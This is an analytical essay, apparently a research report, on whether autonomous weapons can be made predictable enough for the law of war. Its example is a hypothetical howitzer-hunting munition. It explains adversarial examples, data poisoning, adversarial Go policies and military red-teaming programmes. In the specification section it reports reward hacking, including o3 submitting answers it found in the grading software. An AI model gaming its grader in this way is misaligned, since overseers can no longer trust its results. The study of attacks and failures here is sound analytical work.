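The convention's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, made the next decision. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the conference gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument. The group will also recommend the instrument's legal nature, including whether it should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", though the UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty concluded by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted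 that states had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty immediately. It asked them to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. States therefore have until late 2028 to decide whether to put "predictable" back in the text.

### A means of compliance or a separate rule

Predictability may be just a means of meeting existing legal duties, in which case a weapon only has to be predictable enough for its reviewers and users to fulfil them. Or it may deserve a rule of its own, under which an unpredictable weapon would be unlawful even if a particular attack with it broke no other rule.

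In most attacks, a separate ban on unpredictable weapons would make no difference, because a planner who can't predict the weapon can't estimate the harm to civilians either. It would matter on the plain full of tanks if the munition's recognition model had never been tested in that terrain and nobody could say what it would strike or when. If the commander has good grounds to believe that no civilians, wounded soldiers or surrendering soldiers are within its reach, the attack may well satisfy the existing rules, but the ban would forbid it. The ban couldn't replace those rules, though, because it would allow a weapon that predictably attacks every bus it detects.

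The ICRC has treated predictability both as a means of complying with existing law and as something the law should require in itself. In its August 2026 paper, the ICRC said that the ban in paragraph 32, together with the four properties in 39(c), "reflects and operationalizes" the existing prohibition on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. In the same paper, it asked for rules that go beyond existing law, but those it proposed concerned weapons that target people and the kinds of object a weapon may attack. By November, after the group had dropped the four words, the ICRC was asking for a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons.

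The two positions are compatible. If existing law already forbids "blind firing", as the ICRC believes, a separate ban would mostly restate that law, but developers could apply the ban before anyone had a particular attack in mind.

Under current law, predictability is better understood as a means of meeting other legal duties than as a duty itself. The treaty rules are written in terms of expected harm and directing a weapon, and most of the states that defended the four words justified them by those same duties. Switzerland went a little further, saying that the measures in paragraph 39 could also serve purposes beyond compliance because the paragraph only used "should". The best argument for a separate rule is practical. Each state reviews its own weapons, usually in secret, and "anticipate" sets no minimum standard that would stop a lenient reviewer from accepting a very poor forecast.

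### What each would demand of research

If predictability is a means, research has to improve a forecast that somebody is legally required to make. For the howitzer munition, research could supply an error rate measured in terrain like that of the attack, in a form the planner can use. A planner who can't get a better model may instead be able to shrink the search area until few civilian vehicles remain in it, and the law allows either way of making the expected harm acceptable. Under a rule that required all four properties, by contrast, a model that nobody can explain would fail even if testers had measured its errors well.

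A separate rule would also need a measure of predictability and a pass mark, and reliability can't serve as the measure. Take two versions of the howitzer model that each make 1.9 wrong strikes per search on average among the 190 other vehicles. The errors of model A are independent of one another, so the number of wrong strikes has a standard deviation (a measure of how far it typically strays from the average) of

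√(190 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 1.4

Model B's errors come all at once, as in the crane example, with none in nine searches out of ten and nineteen in the tenth. Its standard deviation is

√(0.1 × 19² − 1.9²) ≈ 5.7

Both models have a 1% error rate, so a reliability rule would treat them alike, but a predictability rule could reject B by limiting the spread.

But suppose testers then discover that B's mistakes all involve one make of crane. A planner who knows whether those cranes are in the area can now forecast nineteen wrong strikes if they are and none if they are not. B has become more predictable than A, even though its weights have not changed. The pass mark would therefore have to specify who is predicting and what they know.

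Finding out about the cranes would be useful either way, because the planner could keep B away from building sites. The pass mark matters only if states adopt a separate rule, and neither Australia nor Singapore gave a figure for "adequately".

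## Which research directions do UNIDIR and CSET put forward?

UNIDIR and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, have both set out what needs work before people can depend on systems like the howitzer munition. UNIDIR's researchers start from weapons and the law of war, and mostly ask for better tests, agreed measures and better-informed users. CSET's researchers start from machine learning in general and describe existing technical fields. The two lists aren't wholly independent, because Ioana Puscas interviewed Helen Toner and Andrew Lohn, who have both written for CSET, for UNIDIR's *AI international security* (2023).

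### UNIDIR's proposals

When Holland Michel published *The Black Box, Unlocked* in 2020, it was unclear what part predictability plays in obeying existing law, or how anyone could measure and enforce a suitable level of it. UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines* (2020), which announced the study, gave this as the reason for it. A summary from the time, *UNIDIR New Report on the Predictability and Understandability in Military AI*, lists his five "avenues for action":

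- agree on a common taxonomy of predictability and understandability
- look at what people outside the military have done about both
- study what determines the appropriate level of each
- develop standard metrics for grading them
- assess whether training and testing can give people a robust understanding of an AI system and allow for its unpredictability

Work on appropriate levels might have helped the Geneva delegates quantify "adequately". The proposal for standard metrics is harder to carry out, because Holland Michel also argued that neither quality can be measured on a universal scale. A workable metric would probably have to rate a weapon together with its users and where they use it.

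*Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021) examines the data that autonomous systems collect in combat. Spazian and colleagues list the four most common problems with such data. It may be incomplete, as when smoke hides half a vehicle; low in quality, as when fog blurs the picture; false, as when the enemy has built a decoy; or different from the data the developers used, which is called distribution shift. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes a video of a sales presentation from October 2020 in which an executive boasted that his company's algorithm could tell military vehicles from civilian ones. In the same video, the algorithm marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets.

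Soldiers' legal duties can depend on whether testing reveals such a fault. Spazian and colleagues argue that an armed force would not have to plan for a data problem if a review gave it no specific reason to expect one. For example, soldiers who know from tests that a camera confuses trees with civilians can look out for that error, but they have no reason to suspect that an infrared sensor will mistake a cluster of radiators for people if it never did so in testing.

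This seems to reward a state for testing badly. The duty to gather information before an attack limits the excuse, but it doesn't specify how many makes of crane the howitzer model's testers must try.

UNIDIR connects research to law most directly when it describes what a legal review of an autonomous weapon would involve. According to Spazian and colleagues, reviewers would have to measure how reliably the weapon performs in its intended surroundings and identify what could make it fail, including false data planted by an enemy. They would also have to model each way it could fail and the effects, check that the training and testing environments closely match the intended ones, and judge whether the people using the weapon could anticipate problems or respond to them.

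Spazian and colleagues thought in 2021 that testing techniques would need a significant overhaul first, because existing ones were ill-suited to finding an autonomous system's weaknesses or estimating how likely each was to matter. They also warned that remedies can backfire, since a backup component, for example, makes a system more complicated and may make its operators less watchful.

The list of problems had changed little by 2025. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues (2025) cover data, opacity, testing, attacks on AI systems, and users who misuse or misunderstand the output. They still regard explaining and tracing a model's decisions as an unresolved technical problem. They add that allies who share models and training data could forget that a model that performs well in the desert may not perform well in snow.

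A UNIDIR primer (2023) covers synthetic data, artificial data that imitates the characteristics of real data and can fill gaps in it. For example, engineers with no photographs of howitzers under snow could render some on a computer. The primer describes benefits but also warns of significant risks. One obvious risk is that engineers will also test the model on rendered snow, which would not show whether it works in real snow.

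Drawing on Puscas's study, Persi Paoli and colleagues sort attacks on AI systems by what the attacker wants. Attackers who want the system to perform worse can add corrupted examples to its training data (data poisoning), alter what its sensors see (evasion), or overload it with input it can't process efficiently (a sponge attack). Others want to extract the training data or copy the model. Copying the model doesn't change what the munition strikes, but an enemy could test camouflage on the copy until something worked.

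The 2025 report ends with a ten-step road map, mostly of work for governments, such as a UN process on military AI, national strategies and training for officers. The road map includes methods for testing AI as possible technical supplements to a voluntary code of conduct.

UNIDIR's most recent contribution, *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026), describes situations in which armed forces might use lethal autonomous weapons. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre dates it to 15 June 2026. It appears to be the field manual UNIDIR had announced earlier, with scenarios in the air, on land and at sea, each followed by questions about the law of war. States can use the scenarios to test their tactics and rules of engagement, or to compare how they interpret the law. UNIDIR ran four workshops on them in Geneva between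 31 August and 3 September, according to UNODA, in the same week that delegates were arguing over the word "predictable". A tester could take the operating conditions for a trial from one of the scenarios, though the compendium itself doesn't make any weapon more predictable.

### CSET's three categories

CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a series of briefs by Tim Rudner and Helen Toner, begins by contrasting modern machine learning with older engineering. Control theory, the mathematics of keeping machines such as aircraft stable, lets engineers build complex systems and confirm that they are extremely unlikely to fail. Nobody can yet do this for modern machine learning, so a system may fail in a situation its developers didn't know about.

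The series divides AI safety into three categories:

- **Robustness** is about keeping a system within safe limits even in unfamiliar settings. For the howitzer model, that might mean a desert or a new camouflage pattern.
- **Assurance** is about making a system easy for its human operators to analyse and understand.
- **Specification** is about making a system's behaviour match its designer's intentions. A designer who wants the munition to strike howitzers in use by the enemy, but trains it on pictures labelled only "howitzer", has a specification problem.

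Separate briefs cover robustness, specification and interpretability (research into how a model works internally). A later brief covers uncertainty, or whether a model can reliably estimate how likely it is to be wrong.

All of this research is meant to help AI systems "operate safely and reliably". CSET deliberately leaves out some practical problems, including training operators and fitting AI into existing networks, though it has studied operators' overreliance on machines elsewhere. CSET doesn't give the law of war as a reason for this research. A legal reviewer could still use the results, but would have to work out which ones bear on a legal judgement.

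### How much research each area received

CSET has also tried to count the research. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) searched a map that groups scientific papers by which ones cite each other. They looked for groups that used the vocabulary of AI safety and discarded those whose papers were mostly about something else, which left 13. They then read a random sample of titles and abstracts from each group to estimate the share of relevant papers, and dropped any group below 40%. The eight groups they kept contain 15,197 papers.

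For specification they counted work on reward learning, in which a model learns from people what its goal should be. Adding up their groups gives:

| Area | Papers | Relevant papers (estimate) | Largest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 6,154 | about 5,600 | Inputs designed to fool a model (4,406) |
| Interpretability | 5,004 | about 4,200 | Making models, especially neural networks, easier to interpret (3,521) |
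| Reward learning | 4,039 | about 2,500 to 2,900 | Robots learning from people and working with them (2,252) |

The reward-learning estimate is a range because the brief gives different percentages in two places. Toner and Acharya thought reward learning might belong less clearly to AI safety than the other two areas, because much of the work seemed to have other aims, such as making robots more responsive to individual users. They included it because it is relevant to the problem of specifying a goal.

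The eight groups together made up about 0.8% of the papers in groups devoted mainly to AI. Of the robustness papers, 72% were in the group on inputs designed to fool a model. Toner and Acharya wondered whether that topic's prestige had drawn people away from related problems. The group closest to a weapons reviewer's needs, on testing and verifying machine-learning systems, had 781 papers, or 5% of the total, and some of those were also about fooling models.

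The counts are a poor measure of research on distribution shift, which is probably the most important problem for the howitzer munition. Toner and Acharya left the term out of their search because people use it in so many areas of machine learning. They may also have missed relevant papers in groups they didn't keep. The counts are also out of date, because CSET replaced that version of the map in August 2021.

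Toner and Acharya mention law once, as a possible reason why the European Union came a close second to the United States in interpretability research. The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, may entitle people to an explanation of how a computer has processed their data. Lawyers disagree about whether that covers machine-learning models, but Toner and Acharya suggest that the possibility may have encouraged the research. If they are right, a legal duty can direct research before its exact requirements are known.

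### Where the lists agree and differ

UNIDIR and CSET both want systems that withstand unfamiliar conditions and deliberate attack, and that people can understand. Both also care about testing, but CSET treats it as one part of robustness research, while UNIDIR considers it the main obstacle to legal review.

CSET treats specification and uncertainty as distinct research fields. UNIDIR's five avenues and its 2025 list of technical challenges have no heading for either, although its researchers warn that poor design or coding can bias a system. UNIDIR adds standard metrics, user training and the quality of battlefield data.

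Neither institute gives runtime monitoring a main heading. In runtime monitoring, a separate component watches the system and can stop it. Toner and Acharya's search terms included "fail-safe" and "graceful degradation", and UNIDIR wants reviewers to ask whether users could respond when something goes wrong. The lack of emphasis is surprising, because the duty to cancel or suspend an attack depends on somebody or something noticing a problem in time.

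Only UNIDIR ties research to particular rules of the law of war. Besides the work on legal reviews, Persi Paoli and colleagues link traceability to the duty to investigate alleged violations, and repeated testing to the need for repeated legal review. The link to investigations is sound, but investigating what happened after a strike doesn't help anyone foresee a strike.

They also report an active debate over whether a legal review should check only that a weapon complies with the law of war, or should apply a "system safety approach". The two can give different results. Suppose a safety standard allowed at most one wrong strike per search on average. The howitzer munition, which averages 1.9, would fail even for use in a desert where every vehicle is an enemy fighting vehicle, though a lawyer might well approve that use. A better munition that averaged half a wrong strike would pass, but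 that wouldn't make it lawful to launch it over a road full of ambulances.

### What a research result has to tell somebody

Suppose researchers retrain the howitzer model and halve its false-alarm rate in forests, from 1% to 0.5%. In a forest with 190 other vehicles, the average number of wrong strikes falls from 1.9 to about 1. But a planner about to launch the munitions over a desert still doesn't know the false-alarm rate there. It could be 0.5% or 20%, which among 190 vehicles would mean an average of about one wrong strike or 38.

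Now suppose that testers keep the old model, take it to the desert and measure a false-alarm rate of 1%. The test doesn't make the weapon more reliable, as retraining did, but the planner can now expect about two wrong strikes and compare the likely harm with the value of the howitzers, as the law requires.

For research to do the second job, it has to yield a claim about the weapon that holds under stated operating conditions. The claim must reach a person with a legal duty while that person can still act on it, and it must bear on at least one of the four legal questions. For each direction, that would mean something like this:

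| Direction | Claim it would have to yield | Conditions it depends on | Who needs it, and when | Legal question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Errors stay below a stated rate when terrain, weather or camouflage changes | The changes resemble those the researchers tried | Reviewers before adoption, planners before launch | Direction and limits; expected harm |
| Specification | The training objective matches the rule the weapon must follow | The sensors can detect what the rule refers to | Designers and reviewers, during development | Prohibited use; direction and limits |
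| Uncertainty estimation | Of the objects scored 0.9 for "howitzer", about nine in ten are howitzers | The area has a similar mix of vehicles to the test | Planners, when they set the threshold | Expected harm |
| Interpretability | The model responds to the gun and not to the mud around it | The explanation is true of the model and covers more than a few images | Reviewers, before adoption | Prohibited use; direction and limits |
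| Operator understanding | This crew can anticipate what the weapon will strike | The crew has trained in similar surroundings | Commanders before launch, the crew during the attack | Expected harm; cancellation |
| Verification and testing | A stated failure cannot happen, or happens no more often than a stated rate | The proof's assumptions hold, or the test sites resemble the target area | Reviewers before adoption, planners before launch | Prohibited use; direction and limits; expected harm |
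| Runtime monitoring | The weapon stops within a stated time once a stated condition is broken | The monitor can detect the breach and still has control | Planners before launch, those carrying out the attack until impact | Direction and limits; cancellation |

A true claim can still reach the wrong person or arrive too late. An explanation that takes an engineer a week to produce might help the reviewers, but it won't help a crew whose munition is already circling.

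## Can robustness research make a weapon's effects foreseeable?

Suppose testers measured the howitzer munition's errors in forests, and an army then launches it over a desert. The model still recognises 95% of howitzers, but its training data included few desert vehicles, and it now mistakes 5% of other vehicles for howitzers instead of 1%. In an area with 10 howitzers and 190 other vehicles, the average number of wrong strikes rises from 1.9 to 0.05 × 190 = 9.5, which equals the average number of correct strikes.

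Under the earlier assumptions about who is in or near the vehicles, expected civilian deaths rise from about 3.2 to about 8.2. A planner who relied on the forest figures would have foreseen fewer than half of those deaths.

Robustness research tries to keep a model's errors low when conditions change in this way. It also tries to protect models from enemies who deceive them, which is harder because an enemy looks for the model's weaknesses.

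### Training a model for places it has not seen

Distribution shift has many ordinary causes. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, name changes of place, sensor and season as common ones in drone imagery. (They were testing software that detects such shifts, which is a different remedy from making the model cope with them.)

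The simplest way to prepare a model for unfamiliar conditions is to vary its training images. Software blurs or darkens a picture of a howitzer, or adds fog, and keeps the label "howitzer". A network that relied on details hidden by the fog makes large errors on the new image, so training shifts its weights towards features that remain visible, such as the outline of the barrel. Engineers can also paste the same howitzer onto many backgrounds, so that a muddy field no longer helps to predict the label. In synthetic images, they sometimes choose the colours and lighting at random so that the network can't depend on either. All these methods require someone to think of each kind of variation in advance.

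Domain adaptation uses unlabelled pictures from the new theatre, which a reconnaissance drone could collect. In one common version, a second network takes the numbers that the first network computes partway through processing an image, and predicts from them whether the image shows forest or desert. Training penalises the first network whenever this prediction is right, while still requiring it to label the forest pictures correctly. The first network therefore learns to compute similar numbers for both places, and the engineers hope that the features that identified a howitzer in the forest will also identify one in the desert.

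Without desert labels, though, the network may match one kind of vehicle to another. If half the vehicles in the forest pictures are howitzers and the desert pictures show only trucks, the easiest way to make the two sets look alike may be to treat some trucks as howitzers. Adaptation also changes the weights, so testers have to measure the network's errors again.

A cheaper method is to average two models. Labelled infrared images are scarce, so developers usually take a detector trained on colour photographs and retrain it on infrared ones, which can make it less able to handle unusual images. Medeiros, Belal and colleagues (2025), in *WiSE-OD*, combined each weight of the original detector with the matching weight of the retrained one:

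w = (1 − λ)·w_colour + λ·w_infrared

With λ = 0.5, this is a plain average. They tested it on infrared surveillance images of pedestrians, which they damaged by computer in 14 ways. The procedure comes from ImageNet-C, a damaged version of a standard collection of labelled photographs called ImageNet. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and reflect both missed pedestrians and false detections:

| Test images | Retrained detector | Averaged detector |
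|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 93.7 | 96.1 |
| Mean of the 14 kinds of damage | 56.4 | 75.1 |
| Snow | 13.5 | 66.0 |
| Zoom blur | 11.2 | 22.8 |
| Altered contrast | 0.0 | 10.6 |

Averaging helps a lot with snow and even improves the score on undamaged images. But the detector remains almost useless when the contrast changes severely, which the mean of 75.1 doesn't show. An infrared camera records differences in temperature, so its images have little contrast when people and the ground are about equally warm. A commander would want to know about this weakness before using such a detector at that hour.

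Adding a second kind of camera doesn't remove the problem either. *AVID* (2026) compares colour and infrared images of distant birds and drones by estimating an upper limit on how often a good classifier would confuse the birds with the drones. On clean images the limit is 0.148 for colour and 0.162 for infrared. Severe image damage raises it by an average of 0.132 for colour and 0.052 for infrared, but infrared does worse with one common kind of blur, so which camera is more robust depends on the type of damage.

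### What happens in a real new place

Simulated fog is convenient for testing, but a new country differs from the training country in ways that nobody has simulated. Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026), in *SULAND_v2*, tested the effect of changing country on landmine detectors. These detectors help deminers rather than choose targets, but they have a similar job, finding small military objects in low-altitude images. The team trained 35 versions of nine kinds of detector on Italian images of two types of mine lying on the ground, then tested them on other Italian images and on images from the United States. For each detector, they used the threshold that worked best on Italian images for the American ones too.

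Every detector's overall score fell. The best one in Italy, a small version of a fast detector called YOLOv12, found 85% of the mines there but 40% in the United States. The share of its detections that were wrong rose from about one in twelve to more than half. This resembles the munition's move to the desert, where the share of wrong strikes rises from a sixth to a half.

The overall score of another detector, RF-DETR-Large, fell only from 0.880 to 0.799. D-FINE-XLarge's American detections were correct 98% of the time, up from 91%, but it found 36% of the mines, down from 76%. That change is dangerous for deminers, but it might be acceptable to the planner of an attack, because a munition that misses more howitzers but mistakes fewer other vehicles for them kills fewer people in those vehicles. An overall score that penalises both kinds of error doesn't show which kind has increased.

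The same project also showed how easily testers can misjudge a shift. In the original American data, the labels of the two mine types were swapped by mistake. When Lekhak and colleagues corrected the labels and regraded the same detections, the average score of five detectors rose from 10.5% to 38.2%, which means the swap had caused most of the apparent failure in the United States.

*Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025) gives a more extreme example for infrared targets. One detector scored 0.608, 0.291, 0.543 and 0.001 on four collections of images, where 1 means marking exactly the right pixels. The researchers added one of the collections, which shows tiny ships seen from space, because it differed drastically from the others. Few people would expect a detector to handle such a change without retraining, but the score of 0.001 shows how completely it can fail.

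### When the enemy chooses the picture

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered on purpose to make a model fail. Very small alterations can be enough because a network adds up a great many numbers. Take a very simple model that multiplies the brightness of each of 50,000 pixels by a weight and adds the results. If the weights have an average size of 0.01, and an attacker changes every pixel by 0.01 in whichever direction lowers the total, the total falls by

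50,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 5

With the usual formula for turning such a total into a score, that would lower the score for "howitzer" from 0.9 to about 0.06, although a person would hardly notice the difference. Real networks are more complicated, but small changes can add up in them in much the same way.

An enemy usually can't edit a munition's video feed but can change what the munition films. In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), Matt Turek of the Pentagon agency DARPA described how someone who knows the algorithm can design a sticker that makes it overlook an object or mistake a tank for a school bus.

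Adversarial training is the main defence. Ordinary training asks how the loss would change if each weight changed. Adversarial training first asks how the loss would change if each pixel changed, and shifts the pixels slightly in the direction that makes the loss larger. After several such steps, the software has a picture that the current network finds especially hard. It then adjusts the weights so that the network labels this picture correctly, and repeats the process with the next one. In symbols, the engineers look for weights w that minimise the average of

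max L(w, x + δ, y), over all changes δ no larger than ε

where x is the image, y is the right label and ε is the largest change they allow.

The model learns to resist only the kinds of change that engineers included in its training. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report on a US National Science Foundation workshop, criticises much of this research for assuming "narrow and artificial threat models". Researchers often limit the attacker to tiny changes in pixel values, whereas real disturbances include rain, fog and changes people make to the scene. A camouflage net over a howitzer, for example, changes thousands of pixels by a large amount.

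Recent results on aerial images suggest that adversarial training stops some attacks, but many still succeed. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) reports an attack on vehicle detectors that use colour and infrared cameras together. The attack succeeded 78.4% of the time against an undefended detector and 52.1% of the time after adversarial training. Two other defences, which try to clean up the model's input or its internal signals, only lowered the success rate to 74.5% and 73.3%.

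### How the Go programs lost

Experiments with the board game Go cast doubt on the idea that these detectors are vulnerable only because they aren't very good yet. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which plays far better than any human. They trained an opponent solely to beat it. They could run KataGo's network on any position, but the attack didn't use its weights.

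Wang and colleagues' first opponent got KataGo to end games too early. It won 99.9% of the time against a version that didn't look ahead, and training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that prevented this and trained a new opponent, which found a different weakness: it could get KataGo to let a large ring of stones be captured. The new opponent won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo without look-ahead, and 1,007 of 1,052 when KataGo used a setting that the researchers judged much stronger than the best human players. Both opponents played so badly in general that amateurs could beat them.

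Adversarial training against the ring trick didn't remove the weakness. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes three further attempts at defence, one of which used a different type of network from KataGo's. One defended version withstood the original opponent, but the researchers retrained that opponent with 8% of the computing power used for the defence, and it won again with a slight variation on its old strategy. *Position* (2025), a paper on the security of machine-learning models, finds the same cycle in the history of image classifiers and notes that an attacker needs only one undefended route.

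The most worrying detail for the munition is how little access the attackers needed, because an army that recovers an unexploded one may be able to run its model on as many pictures as it likes. But a painted pattern has to work from many distances and angles, in dust and changing light, whereas a Go player can place stones exactly. Success on a board or in a laboratory doesn't show how often such tricks would work in a war.

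### GARD and SABER

DARPA has funded research on both the defences and this uncertainty. Its GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) aimed to develop defences that work against broad categories of attack, because existing ones were "effective only against particular attacks", according to DARPA's *GARD*. The programme produced a public platform for testing defences, a public software toolbox and a public set of images for studying physical patches. DefenseScoop reported in March 2024 that the programme would wind down that fiscal year and that DARPA had given some of the tools to the Pentagon's AI office. These tools make it easier to evaluate a defence, but the attack results from 2026 suggest that a general defence is still some way off.

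SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), a programme DARPA was publicising by March 2025, attacks complete systems in realistic conditions. DARPA's *SABER* explains that researchers have usually tested attacks under much tighter control than a battlefield allows, so the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". The programme is assembling a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that could enter service within one to three years. Its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that people had concentrated too much on the model, when an enemy could also manipulate the surroundings, sensors or data links. He planned about two years of work, with nine months of exercises on ground vehicles followed by similar exercises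 on drones.

Much of that work still seems to be under way. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract in February, and Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May. DARPA doesn't appear to have published results from the exercises. The exercises could be more useful to a legal reviewer than another laboratory benchmark, because the red team will test the whole weapon system and not only its image classifier.

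### What a reviewer can learn from robustness tests

Lower error rates help planners directly. If robust training brought the desert false-alarm rate down from 5% to 2%, the munition would make 3.8 wrong strikes on average instead of 9.5. But a reviewer also has to decide where the army may use the munition, and for that a test's detailed results matter more than its average. The infrared results broken down by type of damage, for example, would support a restriction on using that detector when contrast is poor. The American landmine results are less helpful, because the camera angle, slope, distance and mine colour all changed along with the country. To find out which change worsened the results, testers would have to vary these factors one at a time.

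Reviewers should look at where developers tested a model as well as how varied its training data was. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a weapon trained on many kinds of landscape but tested only in temperate Europe. Each time the developers adjust it to do better in those tests, they may make it worse in the tropics without noticing.

The best reason to think that testers can forecast a model's performance in places they haven't tested is that models' old and new scores are sometimes closely related. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test photographs by following ImageNet's original procedure. Existing classifiers lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy, but their ranking stayed roughly the same, and their new scores lay close to a straight line when plotted against the old ones. In 2021 John Miller and colleagues found similarly regular relations for many other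 shifts, though not for all. Where such a line exists, testers can fit it using older models tested in both places, then test a new model in one place and estimate its performance in the other.

The landmine results show that this method's predictions can be badly wrong. Of the five sizes of the YOLOv8 detector, the lowest and highest scorers in Italy were also the lowest and highest in the United States. A straight line fitted to those five predicts an American score of about 0.42 for the smallest version of YOLO26, a related detector, but it actually scored 0.235. For one version of Faster R-CNN, an older design, the line predicts 0.32, but the actual score was 0.723. A line fitted to only five points is weak evidence, and a larger collection of models might do better, but the detectors clearly don't all follow one relation. The method also requires labelled images from the new place to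 fit the line, and testers who have those could simply run the new model on them. It would be most useful when developers update a model often and can't repeat the field trial every time.

Any such forecast assumes that conditions in the new place don't depend on the model, but an enemy can change them to fool it. Suppose testers try 1,000 paint schemes on howitzers and find that the model overlooks ten of them. The model would overlook about 1% of the enemy's howitzers if he chose his paint for other reasons, but if he has a captured munition to test against and enough patience, he will find one of the ten schemes and use it on all of them.

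Concealment changes the legal calculation because it reduces the expected military gain proportionally more than the expected civilian deaths. With the forest error rates, a munition that can't detect any of the howitzers still makes 1.9 wrong strikes, which would kill about 1.3 civilians for no military gain. If the planner thinks there is an even chance that the enemy has hidden his howitzers in this way, the expected number destroyed falls from 9.5 to about 4.8, while expected civilian deaths fall only from 3.2 to 2.2. Robustness tests can show the planner which known disguises would work, but estimating how likely the enemy is to use one requires military intelligence.

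The enemy could also put a pattern that the model classifies as a howitzer on civilian trucks, to make the attacker waste munitions or to embarrass him. That would break the law, but under Article 51(8) of Additional Protocol I it wouldn't release the attacker from his duties towards the people in the trucks. Under the reasonable-commander standard, he doesn't have to guess a pattern that nobody has discovered, but he can foresee that an enemy who has faced the same model for months will have looked for one. The longer the munition is in use, therefore, the less he can base his forecast on a false-alarm rate measured before the war.

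## Can the law's demands be written into a weapon's objective?

Suppose robustness research succeeded completely, and the munition recognised every howitzer in any terrain and never mistook anything else for one. It would still strike a howitzer outside a museum, because its engineers trained it to find howitzers. The law permits attacks only on military objectives. CSET likens this kind of specification problem to the story of King Midas, who got what he wished for rather than what he wanted. CSET's example of an easy case is picking out the squares of a picture that contain a traffic light. "Military objective" is harder to specify because it depends partly on facts that cameras don't record.

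### From an intention to a number

The howitzer network learned whatever distinction its labellers made, so if they labelled wrecked and captured howitzers the same as working enemy ones, it will treat them alike. Engineers can instead write a reward, a formula that scores each outcome, and use training software to adjust the model to maximize it. They can also add a constraint, a separate rule that blocks certain actions however highly the model scores them.

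Suppose the reward is +1 for each howitzer struck and −4 for each other vehicle. If the chance that an object is a howitzer is q, striking it earns on average

q − 4(1 − q)

which is positive only when q is above 0.8. Choosing a threshold of 0.8 therefore amounts to judging that one wrong strike is as bad as four destroyed howitzers are good, whether or not the person who chose it thought of it that way. The penalty is also the same for an army truck and an ambulance.

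A reward is usually a measurable stand-in for what the engineers care about, and a learning system may find ways to raise it that they never considered. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a program trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Its reward was the game's score, which players earn by hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets every time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and didn't finish the race, but the program scored about 20% more than human players on average.

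The problem persisted in far more capable models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 sometimes cheated when asked to make a program run faster. In one case, the grading software had already computed the correct answer, and o3 found it and submitted it.

Rewards would be particularly difficult for weapons developers to assign, because they rarely learn for certain who was in a destroyed vehicle. If they rewarded strikes that analysts judged correct from the munition's own footage, training would favour correct strikes, but also mistaken ones whose footage didn't show the mistake.

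### What a sensor can register

The easiest legal concept to encode is an object that is military by nature, such as a tank. Its hull, tracks and gun are visible on camera, and its function doesn't depend on who is inside. "Tank" is therefore a good proxy for "military objective", though the picture may not show which side the tank belongs to or whether it still works. Engineers can handle some of these exceptions without changing the model, by using radio transponders to identify friendly tanks and maps to exclude museums that display tanks.

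Other objects are military only because of how the enemy is using them. The ICRC's August 2026 paper gives the example of a civilian bus that carried military personnel but went back to purely civilian use before the strike. It may look exactly the same from above at both times. Suppose engineers train a model on pictures of buses from a road behind the front, 60% of which were carrying troops, and nothing in the pictures shows which. If the model gives every bus the score p for "carrying troops", its average loss is

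−0.6 ln(p) − 0.4 ln(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 0.6. Training will push the model towards giving every bus 0.6, and neither a larger network nor more pictures of the same kind will improve on that. A drone that watched soldiers board would do better, but its information goes stale. If a fifth of the buses still carrying troops return to civilian work each hour, only about half (0.8³) of those that loaded at noon are still military objectives at three o'clock.

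The rules on attacking people are even harder to write into an objective. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on a fighter who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender" or is too badly wounded to defend himself, as long as he doesn't fight on or try to escape. A camera can register raised hands, a white cloth or a body lying still, but these are only signs of an intention or an injury. A motionless man may be unconscious or aiming a rifle, and a wounded man may be unable to lift his arms. Near Bakhmut in May 2023, a Russian soldier pleaded by gestures with the crew of a Ukrainian drone. They understood him without needing a list of gestures written in advance, and dropped a note telling him to follow the drone.

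The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could be used against people without a significant risk of violating the law. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people. This would reduce the problem of surrender but not remove it, because a tank crew can surrender too.

Proportionality is the hardest of these concepts to encode. Software can count the people visible to a camera and estimate how many of them a warhead would reach, but people indoors are out of sight. The image also doesn't show the military advantage of a strike. Destroying a howitzer may be worth a great deal if troops have to cross a bridge within its range tomorrow, and very little if the enemy is about to abandon it. The law sets no fixed ratio between military advantage and civilian deaths. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* describes this as a tension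 between the relative indeterminacy of targeting law and AI's need for clear parameters. Some people think no machine should weigh lives against military advantage, however good its parameters.

### Arkin's ethical governor
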